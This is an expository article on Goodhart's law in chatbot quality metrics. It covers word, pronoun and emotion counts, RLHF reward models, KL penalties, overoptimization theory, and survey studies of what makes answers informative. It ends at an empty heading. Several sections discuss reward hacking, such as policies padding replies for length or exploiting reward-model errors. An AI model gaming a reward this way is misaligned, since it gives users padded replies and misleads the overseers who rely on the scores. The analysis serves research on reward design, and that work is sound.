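# Goodhart's law in conversational quality metrics: when length and emotional words stop tracking information

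## What conversational quality metrics count and what they stand for

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. Conversational quality metrics are scores that a program gives to a chatbot's reply or to what a person tells a chatbot. Many of these scores depend on counts of features such as words, first-person pronouns or emotional words. Higher counts often accompany more informative text. But when developers use these counts as targets to train and steer systems, text can grow longer or more emotional without telling its reader anything more.

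Suppose a university's survey chatbot asks students what made it hard to get academic support. One student writes, "The tutoring centre closes at five and evening labs end at six." Another writes, "I hated it. I felt so awful about everything, and my whole term was horrible, and it still makes me sad and angry whenever I think about what I went through." The first answer has 12 words and identifies a problem the university could fix. The second has 31 words, six first-person pronouns and five strongly emotional words. It may well be sincere, but an administrator learns from it only that the student is unhappy, not why. Yet a metric that counts words, first-person pronouns or emotional words ranks the second answer far above the first.

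### Why designers count features

A human reader could rank those two answers correctly in seconds, but volume and timing make rating by hand difficult. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, compared a chatbot survey with an ordinary web form among 582 video-game players and collected more than 11,000 free-text answers. Two researchers rated a sample separately, reconciled their criteria, and then judged answers by hand. This took so much work that they coded only 5,238 answers, those to the nine questions that mattered most to their market-research partner.

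Hand-coding is also too slow for a chatbot that has to choose its next question. In *AURA*, Tang and Shang (2025) give this as their reason for automating the judgement. Their survey chatbot, also called AURA, asks students and staff about campus life and needs a score after every answer. A program can count words immediately, and the count then serves as a proxy metric, a measurable feature used in place of the quality one cares about. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue that every metric is a proxy in this sense. For example, a company that wants to know what its users like measures what they click.

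### Three countable features

Length is the simplest feature. Programs count words or tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Like many survey researchers before them, Tang and Shang treat length as a rough sign of effort and content. What counts as long depends on the setting. In web surveys, an answer of about 50 words counts as substantial, but the median answer in the 467 chatbot exchanges they studied had ten. Their length score therefore rises with each word up to 29, the 75th percentile in their data, and then stays flat.

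Self-disclosure means telling another party something personal. Survey designers value it because "I felt excluded when..." tends to yield more useful information than "Some students experience exclusion". Programs usually approximate it by counting words such as "I", "me", "my" and "our". The list often comes from LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a text-analysis program whose dictionary sorts words into grammatical and psychological categories. Its pronoun score is the percentage of a text's words that are pronouns, and LIWC's guide calls the psychological meaning of that percentage "less clear".

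Tang and Shang count the pronouns rather than taking a percentage, and give full marks at three. They reason that a percentage falls as an answer grows, even if the person discloses just as much. But a count can rise with length, since a longer answer has room for more pronouns. In their data the pronoun score and the length score correlated at 0.86, so the two features carry much the same information. Xiao and colleagues instead read each participant's self-introduction and counted the personal facts in it, such as age, gender and hobbies. By that method, a man who gave his age, living situation and favourite games disclosed a good deal, while a person who wrote only that they played Mario Kart disclosed very little, whatever pronouns either of them used.

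VADER, a widely used tool for scoring emotional words, combines a sentiment lexicon with five rules for how grammar and emphasis alter intensity. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) asked ten people to rate each candidate word, slang term or emoticon from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and kept just over 7,500 entries. "Okay" has a rating of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Simpler lexicons record only whether a word is positive or negative, so they count "okay" and "exceptional" the same. Hutto and Gilbert designed VADER for social media and made it fast enough for streaming text, which also suits it to a live chatbot.

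AURA takes the size of VADER's overall score and drops the sign, so delight and rage count equally. The idea is that strong feeling shows that a respondent cares about the topic. But VADER measures how pleasant or unpleasant the language is, while Tang and Shang want to know how intensely the person feels. In the research they cite, extreme pleasantness or unpleasantness correlates with emotional arousal at only about 0.40. The raters also judged each word without context. A high score can show that "horrible" occurs in an answer, but not what was horrible.

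### What "informative" can mean

All three features are proxies for informativeness, which is how much information a text gives readers that is relevant to their question. Researchers measure informativeness in several ways, and a proxy may track one measure but not another.

One approach comes from information theory. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word)

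A word that makes up one in every 16 words of English has a surprisal of 4 bits, and a rarer word that makes up one in 1,024 has 10. Xiao and colleagues estimated word frequencies from four collections of English text and added up the surprisal of every word a participant wrote. Each extra word adds bits, so this total tends to rise with length, and the two correlated at 0.84 across their 582 participants. *What Makes a Good Response?* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026) uses the average surprisal per word to separate surprisal from length. Neither the total nor the average depends on whether the words are relevant to the question.

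Xiao and colleagues based their metric on the maxims for cooperative speakers that the philosopher H. P. Grice set out in 1975. Under his maxim of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires, but no more. The survey metric keeps only the first half, which the researchers phrase as being "as informative as possible". Because the metric is a sum with no upper limit, it cannot show when an answer is longer than its reader needs. This omission matters for length inflation, the growth of replies without a matching growth in informativeness, because padded replies break the half of the maxim that the metric leaves out.

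Quality can also mean relevance. Xiao and colleagues scored relevance by hand from 0, for gibberish, to 2, for an answer that addresses the question directly. Ivey and colleagues separate relevance to the question an interviewer has just asked from relevance to the study's research question. A firefighter who says "twelve years" when asked about length of service has fully answered the interviewer's question, but may have contributed nothing to a study of mindfulness. Length can also affect relevance metrics. *InterviewPlayground* (2026), a simulation environment for testing AI interviewers, includes a metric that multiplies each answer's relevance score by its length and adds up the results, so an answer half as relevant as another but three times as long adds more to the total.

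Accuracy corresponds to another of Grice's maxims, that speakers should be truthful. Xiao and colleagues did not measure it because they found it too hard to assess. Nobody can look up whether a participant really enjoyed a game trailer. But an evaluator can often check a chatbot's reply to a factual question against a known answer, so factual accuracy is more practical to measure in a model's replies than in survey responses.

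The most demanding definition is based on whether anyone used the answer. Ivey and colleagues collected 343 interview transcripts from 14 finished research projects and compared 16,940 responses with the results sections of the projects' papers. A language model rated each response from 1 (unrelated to a result or contradicting it) to 5 (appearing in the results or serving as a primary source for them). A response's final score was its highest rating against any part of the results. Emotion can count, because a response whose sentiment matches a conclusion earns a 4, so the angry student might score well in a study of distress and badly in a study of tutoring hours. The measure comes close to what a researcher wants from an interview, but it requires a finished paper, so it cannot guide a chatbot during the conversation.

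### How a score shapes a model's own replies

A metric becomes risky when a system changes its behaviour to raise the metric's score, and does little harm when it only describes text. Conversational systems change their behaviour in this way through two kinds of feedback loop.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the technique, which shapes what a model writes, into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between replies to the same prompt and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. The reward model is trained to give the preferred reply a higher number than the rejected one. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement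 learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. People no longer judge the replies in this step, so any quirk in the reward model directly affects training.

Length can matter in this loop even if nobody writes a word count into it. Lambert observes that average users often like longer, more complete answers, which can seem more thorough or trustworthy to someone judging quickly. A reward model that learns from such choices can learn to score longer replies higher.

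Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is one of the algorithms that carry out the last step. The policy writes several replies to one prompt, and the algorithm compares each reply's score with the others:

advantage = (reply's score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four replies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the best has an advantage of about 1.4. It has the same advantage if the scores are 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, because dividing by the standard deviation stretches small differences. Lambert notes this bias towards prompts on which scores barely vary. A reward model that scores longer replies only slightly higher can therefore still push training strongly towards length on prompts where the replies are otherwise equally good.

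Developers usually restrain the policy with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

reward used in training = reward-model score − λ × KL(policy, starting model)

The penalty grows when the policy often produces text that had a low probability under the starting model. The number λ sets the penalty's strength. A large λ keeps the policy close to the starting model, though training may then take more steps. The penalty measures only distance from that model, so it restrains good and bad changes alike.

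Best-of-n selection uses the same scores without training the model on them. The model writes n replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This is still a form of optimisation. If longer replies tend to score higher, the highest-scoring of 20 replies will tend to be longer than one drawn at random.

### How a score shapes what people are asked

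In the other loop, a person writes the text and the chatbot influences it through its questions. In AURA, for example, the program computes a composite score, LSDE, from each answer's length, self-disclosure, emotion and specificity (the presence of named entities, times and places). It uses the score to assign the respondent to an engagement state. For each state, a table lists estimates of how much each of five question types will raise the score. The types include a request for specifics, an invitation to elaborate and a validating remark. The chatbot usually picks the type with the highest estimate, but with a fixed probability of 30% it explores instead to discover what else works. The change in score after the person's next answer is the reward that updates the table.

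The policy is the rule for choosing questions. Tang and Shang first fill the table from 96 earlier conversations and reset it for each new respondent, so all the adaptation happens within 10 to 15 exchanges. Such a policy can favour questions that draw out padding, though it cannot pad an answer itself. If asking how an event felt brings more pronouns and emotional words than asking when it happened, the table will come to favour the question about feelings, even if the university needed to know the date.

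### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975. As Thomas and Uminsky recount, central banks in several countries had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had a stable relationship to it, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both versions are rules of thumb, and theorists have since formalized the law.

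The corresponding term in machine learning is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose. Thomas and Uminsky give the example of a program, modelled on the Go player AlphaGo, that learned to pass forever when the rules allowed passing. Lambert distinguishes this kind of failure from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. A model that over-optimises a proxy gets better at raising the score on new prompts as well as old ones. Testing it on more prompts with the same reward model would therefore not expose the gap between the score and the goal.

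Automatic essay grading shows how far a score based on countable features of text can differ from the quality of the writing. When Thomas and Uminsky wrote, at least 22 American states were using such software, which relied mainly on sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar. Computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scored well.

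## Theory: when a rising metric stops meaning more information

An essay grader can give gibberish a high score for long sentences and a wide vocabulary, which often do accompany good writing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain how a reward model could fail in the same way over length. More informative answers are better and usually longer, so a reward model trained on people's preferences may learn to score length itself. Optimising against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had seen a version of this in other experiments, where their optimised models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

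### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four forms, several of which can occur at once. Garrabrant first described the forms in an essay called *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the metric. Picking the longest survey answers selects partly for content and partly for wordiness, so the chosen answers are less informative than their length suggests, though still more informative than average. Gao and colleagues show that if the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the share of each extra point on the metric that reflects the goal is the goal's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. With equal variances, that share is half. Every imperfect metric has this problem, but it never makes a higher score a sign of less information.

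Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the metric without raising whatever normally makes it high. People write longer answers when they have more to report, but telling them to write 300 words doesn't give them more to report. Similarly, a survey chatbot can raise the number of first-person pronouns in people's answers by asking them to begin each sentence with "I". Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing students' test scores, which doesn't teach the students anything.

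Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the metric beyond the range in which anyone has observed its link to the goal. Suppose the replies in a reward model's training data contain up to three sympathetic phrases, and the replies with more tend to be better. This pattern is not evidence that a reply with 15 would be better still.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. If a survey company pays a bonus for high-scoring answers, respondents can paste in filler to earn it, and the score then partly measures how much they want the bonus. Gao and colleagues did not expect this form in their experiments, because they thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

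### Selecting a long answer or padding a short one

A small calculation shows how much it matters whether an answer is long naturally or because of padding. Measure length and informativeness in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.7. The longest 1% of answers are at least 2.33 deviations above average. For an answer that reached exactly that length naturally,

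expected informativeness = 0.7 × 2.33 = 1.63

Only about one in 90 such answers is less informative than the average answer. If someone pads an average answer with filler until it is just as long, its informativeness stays at 0, but a program that counts words gives it the same score as these longer answers.

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant points out that the causal form disappears if one only samples high-scoring cases and does nothing to raise the score. Best-of-n selection samples this way. The longest of 100 natural answers is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean length, with an expected informativeness of 1.76. But this works only if the candidates are natural, because if the model already pads some replies, choosing the longest will favour the padded ones.

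Padding does not always change the correlation between length and informativeness. If every writer adds the same amount of filler, the correlation stays at 0.7, even though average length rises and average informativeness does not. If writers add varying amounts unrelated to content, the correlation falls. Filler with three times the variance of natural length would halve it to 0.35.

### Why limited effort goes into padding

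An optimiser favours padding when it raises the score more for the same effort. Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) recounts an example from Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 work.

Paying teachers according to their students' test scores encourages them to spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary avoids that incentive.

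The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. Suppose a relevant fact and a sentence of filler each add 12 words, but the fact takes three units of effort to find and check, while the filler takes one. With nine units of effort, the chatbot can write three facts in 36 words or nine sentences of filler in 108. If the score is a word count, an optimiser that maximises it will produce filler, even without any intention to deceive.

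Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn this into a general model in which an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns on each. The system weights each dimension by a blend of how much the designer values it and how much the evaluation rewards it. Wang and Huang prove that if the evaluation leaves out some dimensions, the system divides its effort differently from the ideal and the overall result is worse.

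Suppose a designer places 80% of the value on informativeness and 20% on fullness of expression, but the evaluation rewards only length, which tracks fullness. If the system's effort follows an equal blend of the designer's weights and the evaluation's, the weights become 0.4 for informativeness and 0.6 for fullness. When quality grows with the square root of effort, the system should ideally put 94% of its effort into informativeness. It puts in 31%, and the value to the designer falls by about a quarter. Wang and Huang divide each blended weight by the designer's own weight to get a "distortion index", here 0.5 for informativeness and 3 for fullness. With equal returns to effort, an index above 1 on a rewarded dimension predicts too much effort there, such as needlessly long replies.

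Wang and Huang call reward hacking inevitable under any finite evaluation, a stronger claim than their equations support. The proof assumes that at least one dimension earns no reward. In the same model, a single score that rewarded every dimension in proportion to its value would cause no distortion. They also acknowledge that the problem shrinks when effort on a rewarded dimension improves an unrewarded one, as when a chatbot has to look something up to write a longer answer.

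### What the distribution of the error decides

Selection can fail even when nobody pads anything. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the metric as a sum:

metric = goal + error

For a length score, the error is the amount by which the score overstates or understates informativeness. El-Mhamdi and Hoang keep only the cases above some threshold on the metric, raise the threshold, and work out what happens to the goal. The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. In a normal distribution they become rare very fast. In a power law, which has a heavy tail, they remain common enough to matter. When the goal and the error are independent, the main cases are:

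| Goal | Error | Effect of raising the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, while its correlation with the metric slowly fades |
| Bounded | Exponential | The goal rises and then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its original average |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The goal keeps rising and the metric becomes an excellent guide |

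The fall in the third case occurs because, with a power-law error, the larger the error a text needs to reach the threshold, the further it is expected to exceed the threshold if it passes. Take a threshold of 10 and a power law whose density falls with the fourth power of the error. A text with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and its expected score if it passes is 15. A text with a goal value of 1 needs an error of only 9, and its expected score if it passes is 14.5. Among the texts that pass, the worse one therefore tends to score higher.

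El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective one can safely be when errors have heavy tails. At a correlation of 0.9, selecting anything narrower than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits depend on the heavy tails, since a stricter threshold still helps when errors are normally distributed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the goal. In their terms, there is no Goodhart effect when the metric stays correlated with the goal and the goal approaches its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation fades but the goal still approaches its maximum. In the weak case, the goal stalls below its maximum, and in the strong case, it falls to its minimum.

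By these definitions, selecting natural answers by length in the example above is benign. The longest 1% have an average informativeness of 1.87, even though the correlation between length and informativeness among them is only about 0.29 because their lengths are so similar. A weak correlation among top-scoring texts therefore does not show that selection has stopped working. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that normal distributions remain benign even when the error depends on the goal, as long as the goal varies more than the error.

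In their strong case, the goal is exponentially distributed, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. A chatbot that rambles most when it knows least would behave similarly. Raising the threshold then selects for rambling, and the average goal value falls towards zero. The average falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, so the weight of the tail alone does not determine the damage.

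Capping the score, as AURA does at 29 words, limits how large the error can get, but 29 words of filler still receive the maximum score.

Feedback between a system and its users can also create large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender and a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The metric underestimated this drift. The metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms, but the algorithm with the best metric score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, where another candidate scored 56,539. The simulation is deliberately simple, but a survey chatbot has a similar loop if its questions change how people answer later ones.

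### What a KL penalty does with a bonus per word

Reinforcement learning usually has no threshold. Instead, it trades reward against the KL penalty. Current post-training methods optimise an objective of this kind, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes, and its ideal solution has a simple form:

optimal policy(reply) = starting model(reply) × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here β is the strength of the penalty, written λ in the training formula earlier, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution follows from rewriting the training objective:

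average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model) = β log Z − β × KL(policy, optimal policy)

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals the optimum, so no other policy can do better.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.001 for every word, and β is 0.05. Each extra word then multiplies a reply's probability, relative to other replies, by exp(0.001/0.05), or about 1.02. If two replies are equally good and the starting model was equally likely to produce either, the trained policy is 7.4 times as likely to produce the longer one when the difference is 100 words, and about 400 times as likely when it is 300 words.

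The effect on average length depends on the starting model. If the lengths of its replies to a prompt are normally distributed with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, the bonus moves the mean to 250. Halving β moves it to 300. If the lengths instead follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 200, each extra word makes a reply about 0.5% less likely, while the bonus makes it 2% more likely. At the optimum, replies therefore cluster near the maximum length the developers allow.

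Whether the longer replies are also more informative depends on the starting model too. The optimum changes the probabilities of replies this model could already write, so it is more like selecting long replies than padding short ones. Suppose length and informativeness are normally distributed among the model's replies to the same prompt, with a correlation of 0.7. Raising average length by one standard deviation then raises average informativeness by 0.7 standard deviations. If the two are unrelated, replies get longer without becoming more informative. A correlation across different prompts is not enough to distinguish these cases, because it may only show that harder questions need longer answers.

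Reweighting can also make a rare bad reply common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies that start with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The rare reply is the least acceptable but has the highest reward. If its reward is 0.1 higher than the best reply's and β is 0.025, it goes from about one twenty-fifth as likely as the best reply to more than twice as likely.

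Heavy-tailed reward errors can defeat the KL penalty entirely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no more useful. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally writes a reply with an enormous error. The more extreme the error, the less often the policy needs to write such a reply, so its KL divergence from the starting model shrinks towards zero. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a penalty that uses Rényi divergence instead of KL and limits the influence of extreme rewards.

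### The rise and fall of true reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 series to test how true reward changes as optimisation increases. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its "gold" scores as the true reward and used them to label the preference data for smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

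The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b as constants fitted to the data, the curves were:

best-of-n selection: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early gains and b the later decline. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose that formula using n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since regressional Goodhart with normal noise would slow the gains but never reverse them.

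In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance from the starting model. Stopping early can still be valuable. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also used a larger reward model as the true reward, and its starting policy scored 16.4. After training, the score was 9.2 without a penalty and 16.8 with the best KL penalty tested.

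When the true reward is itself a model, the experiment cannot detect that model's own biases. If the 6-billion-parameter model had learned from the people who trained it to score longer replies higher, longer replies would have counted as real improvements. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

The decline is also somewhat puzzling. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. According to their theorem, light tails should prevent a decline if errors are independent of quality. They suspect that the errors are not independent, and that replies that exploit a reward model's mistakes also tend to be worse. They also suggest that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

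Sometimes true reward does not rise even at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model was trained on a reward for surface features. Its proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while its true reward stayed around zero. This looks more like the weak case than the rise and fall in Gao's curves.

### Stopping before the decline

If true reward rises before it falls, developers could in principle stop training at the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) works out when this is possible in small decision problems, such as finding a route across a grid. It represents each policy as a point in a many-sided shape, based on how often the policy takes each action in each state, and each reward as a direction. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it hits a wall of the shape, then slides it along the wall. If the angle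 between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving toward the wall improves both, but sliding along it may reduce the true reward.

Under their rule, training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below a set fraction of its steepest possible gain. The fraction is the sine of the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward. If that angle is 45 degrees, training stops when the gain per unit of distance falls below 71% of the maximum.

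Without the rule, true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of their experiments. The rule prevented every such drop, but it often stopped too soon because it guards against the worst case. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle, because the guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger. The experiments did not involve language models. The exact calculation would be impractical for those, although Karwowski and colleagues suggest that expert judgements could help estimate the angle.

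### What a correlation leaves open

Without measured distributions, theory can promise very little from a correlation alone. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a minimum gain in the goal from r, the correlation between metric and goal under the starting policy:

gain in goal ≥ (gain in metric − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

Both gains are in standard deviations, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which penalises unusual replies more heavily than KL divergence does. In the length example, where r is 0.7, if reweighting lengthens the average answer by one standard deviation, informativeness is guaranteed to rise by only 0.09, although it actually rises by 0.7 if everything is normally distributed. At two standard deviations the guaranteed minimum is negative, so a correlation of 0.7 no longer rules out a fall in informativeness.

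A more precise prediction requires knowing the joint distribution of score and informativeness, including its extremes, which are hard to observe. Kwa and colleagues sampled 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 generated by a language model, but they could not rule out a heavier tail because there are far too many possible sequences to search. They also measured the tail of the reward, which only suggests the shape of the error's tail.

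Whether a metric tracks information also depends on which texts it scores. Developers usually check a metric on a fixed set of texts, the audit distribution. The texts a policy writes after training form a policy-induced distribution, which may include padding that was rare or absent in the audit. Even someone who knew the audit texts perfectly could not tell from them how easily a policy can add words without adding facts. To find out, researchers have to reward length and measure how informative the texts the policy then writes are.

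## Correlational studies: whether long, personal or surprising answers are useful

Optimisation can weaken the link between a proxy and informativeness only if the two were already linked. Several studies have measured this link in surveys and interviews that did not reward people for long, personal or unusual answers. The studies define informativeness differently, and the link looks strongest where the measure of informativeness itself grows with length.

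### Surprisal added up over words

For their survey of video-game players, Xiao and colleagues defined informativeness as total surprisal:

informativeness = Σ log₂(1 ÷ frequency of the word in English)

Every term is above zero, so even a stock phrase such as "at the end of the day" adds roughly 40 bits to an answer on any subject. The same sum equals

total surprisal = number of words × average surprisal per word

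A high correlation with length is therefore almost inevitable. If every participant drew words at random from the same stock, averaging 10 bits per word with a standard deviation of 4, the spread of word counts in this survey would produce a correlation of about 0.998. The observed correlation of 0.84 is lower, presumably because some participants used rarer words than others.

The chatbot in this survey acknowledged answers and asked for more, while the web form only showed the questions. Xiao and colleagues report that the chatbot collected 39% more information. Dividing each group's total by its word count shows where the extra information came from:

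| Average per participant | Chatbot (282 people) | Web form (300 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 90.1 | 64.0 | +41% |
| Total surprisal | 283.3 | 203.5 | +39% |
| Surprisal per word | 3.14 | 3.18 | −1% |
| Relevance, coded by hand | 15.7 | 14.1 | +12% |
| Quality index, coded by hand | 27.3 | 21.7 | +26% |

The chatbot group's words were no more surprising than the other group's. There were simply more of them. (The per-word averages are too low to be bits, since even "the", the most common word in English, has about 4. Logarithms to base 10 would give values of this size, and the comparison holds in either unit.)

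The hand-coded measures give better evidence that the chatbot helped. The quality index, which multiplies each answer's relevance, clarity and specificity and adds up the products, was also higher for the chatbot. Some of this advantage may come from who finished, because 54% of the eligible people who opened the chatbot survey completed it, compared with 24% for the web form.

Across all 582 participants, length correlated moderately with specificity (0.55), clarity (0.41) and relevance (0.31). The coding rules account for part of these correlations, because the top score for specificity required detailed examples and the top score for clarity required full sentences. The answer "very good", for example, lost a point for clarity because it was a fragment. Self-disclosure, the number of personal facts in the self-introduction, correlated more weakly with specificity (0.25) and relevance (0.18).

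*Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of follow-up question among 64 participants. Like earlier studies of survey chatbots, it scored answers for informativeness, relevance, specificity and clarity. None of these scores depends on whether a researcher could use the answer.

### Which answers contributed to the findings

Ivey and colleagues compared ten measures with a 1-to-5 rating of how much a response contributed to the results of a finished research project. A program computed three of the measures: response length, the ratio of response length to question length, and average surprisal. GPT-5.4 rated the other seven on a scale from 1 to 3.

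The 16,940 responses are not independent, because one participant gave many of them and several participants belonged to the same project. Ivey and colleagues therefore fitted a linear mixed-effects model:

contribution = baseline + Σ (coefficient × measure) + project effect + participant effect + error

The project and participant effects allow for some projects and some people scoring higher throughout. Without them, one unusually productive project could make its participants' habits look valuable in general. The standardised coefficients were:

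| Measure | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a research question | 0.536 | 0.523 to 0.549 |
| Attributed meaning (personal significance) | 0.137 | 0.124 to 0.150 |
| Specificity | 0.056 | 0.041 to 0.071 |
| Response length | 0.048 | 0.032 to 0.064 |
| Relevance to the interviewer's question | 0.039 | 0.027 to 0.051 |
| Spontaneity (adding to what the question supplied) | 0.037 | 0.023 to 0.051 |
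| Self-reportedness (making sense out of context) | 0.016 | 0.002 to 0.029 |
| Average surprisal | 0.009 | −0.002 to 0.020 |
| Ratio of response length to question length | 0.002 | −0.012 to 0.016 |
| Clarity | 0.001 | −0.011 to 0.012 |

The last three are not statistically significant. Together, the ten measures explain 50.6% of the variation in contribution, and adding project and participant effects raises this to 58.3%.

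A coefficient of 0.048 means that a response one standard deviation longer than another, but equal on the other nine measures, is expected to score 0.048 standard deviations higher on contribution. Relevance to a research question has a coefficient 11 times as large. The overall correlation between length and contribution could be much higher than the coefficient for length. The other nine measures explain about 56% of the variation in length, so when a long answer is also relevant and specific, most of its higher expected score comes from those measures. The coefficient is more useful than the correlation to a designer thinking of rewarding word counts, because padding adds words without adding relevance.

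Ivey and colleagues also replaced average surprisal and length in the model with total surprisal. Its coefficient was 0.041, and the model explained no more of the variation than before. Total surprisal therefore predicted contribution only as a proxy for length, and rare vocabulary added no detectable predictive power.

### Personal meaning and emotional words

Attributed meaning had the second-largest coefficient, so one personal quality did predict value. It differs from the self-disclosure that programs usually count. A response gets a 2 if it indicates that an experience mattered to the speaker, and a 3 only if it also explains why it mattered. The student who wrote "I hated it" and "it still makes me sad and angry" would probably get a 2. A student who explained that they were the first in their family to attend university and that tutoring was the only place they could ask basic questions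 would get a 3, even with few emotional words.

Neither emotional words nor first-person pronouns were among the ten measures. The result for attributed meaning therefore doesn't justify rewarding either count.

The same study gives some reason to doubt that emotional support elicits useful answers. Ivey and colleagues sorted the interviewers' techniques into five groups by the quality of the responses that followed. Follow-up, direct and indirect questions made up the top group. Statements of support and rapport-building came fourth, ahead only of introductions and background questions. But interviewers often offer support without asking for information, and their support might improve answers later in the interview, a possibility Ivey and colleagues leave for future work.

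### How far to trust the AI judge

Most of these results depend on ratings by a language model. To check those ratings, three graduate students with experience of analysing interviews each rated the same 100 excerpts on eight scales. Ivey and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For contribution to the findings, alpha was 0.754 among the students and 0.757 between GPT-5.4 and the students' median rating. Agreement was lowest on clarity, at about 0.60 in both comparisons.

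Noisy ratings could hide a real effect, so clarity might matter more than its coefficient suggests. Ivey and colleagues tested this by adding further noise to the ratings, measuring how the coefficients changed, and extrapolating back to ratings without error. Clarity and average surprisal remained insignificant, and length kept a small significant effect. Spontaneity and the two weaker relevance-like measures, relevance to the interviewer's question and self-reportedness, were no longer significant. Relevance to a research question also remained the strongest predictor when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT-5.4 and when the researchers reworded the prompts.

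Relevance's lead over length and surprisal may still be exaggerated. The same model rated relevance and contribution, so its quirks could affect both scores, whereas a program calculated length and surprisal. The two ratings also overlap in meaning, since a results section is supposed to answer the research questions. Ivey and colleagues reduced this problem by basing the questions on each project's initial goals and leaving out its findings.

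The judge may also be biased towards length. Of the 40 cases where its ratings differed most from the students', ten were short replies such as "mm-hmm", which it rated lower than the students did on most measures. If this bias affected the contribution scores across the full dataset, even the small coefficient for length could be too high.

### More words and more themes

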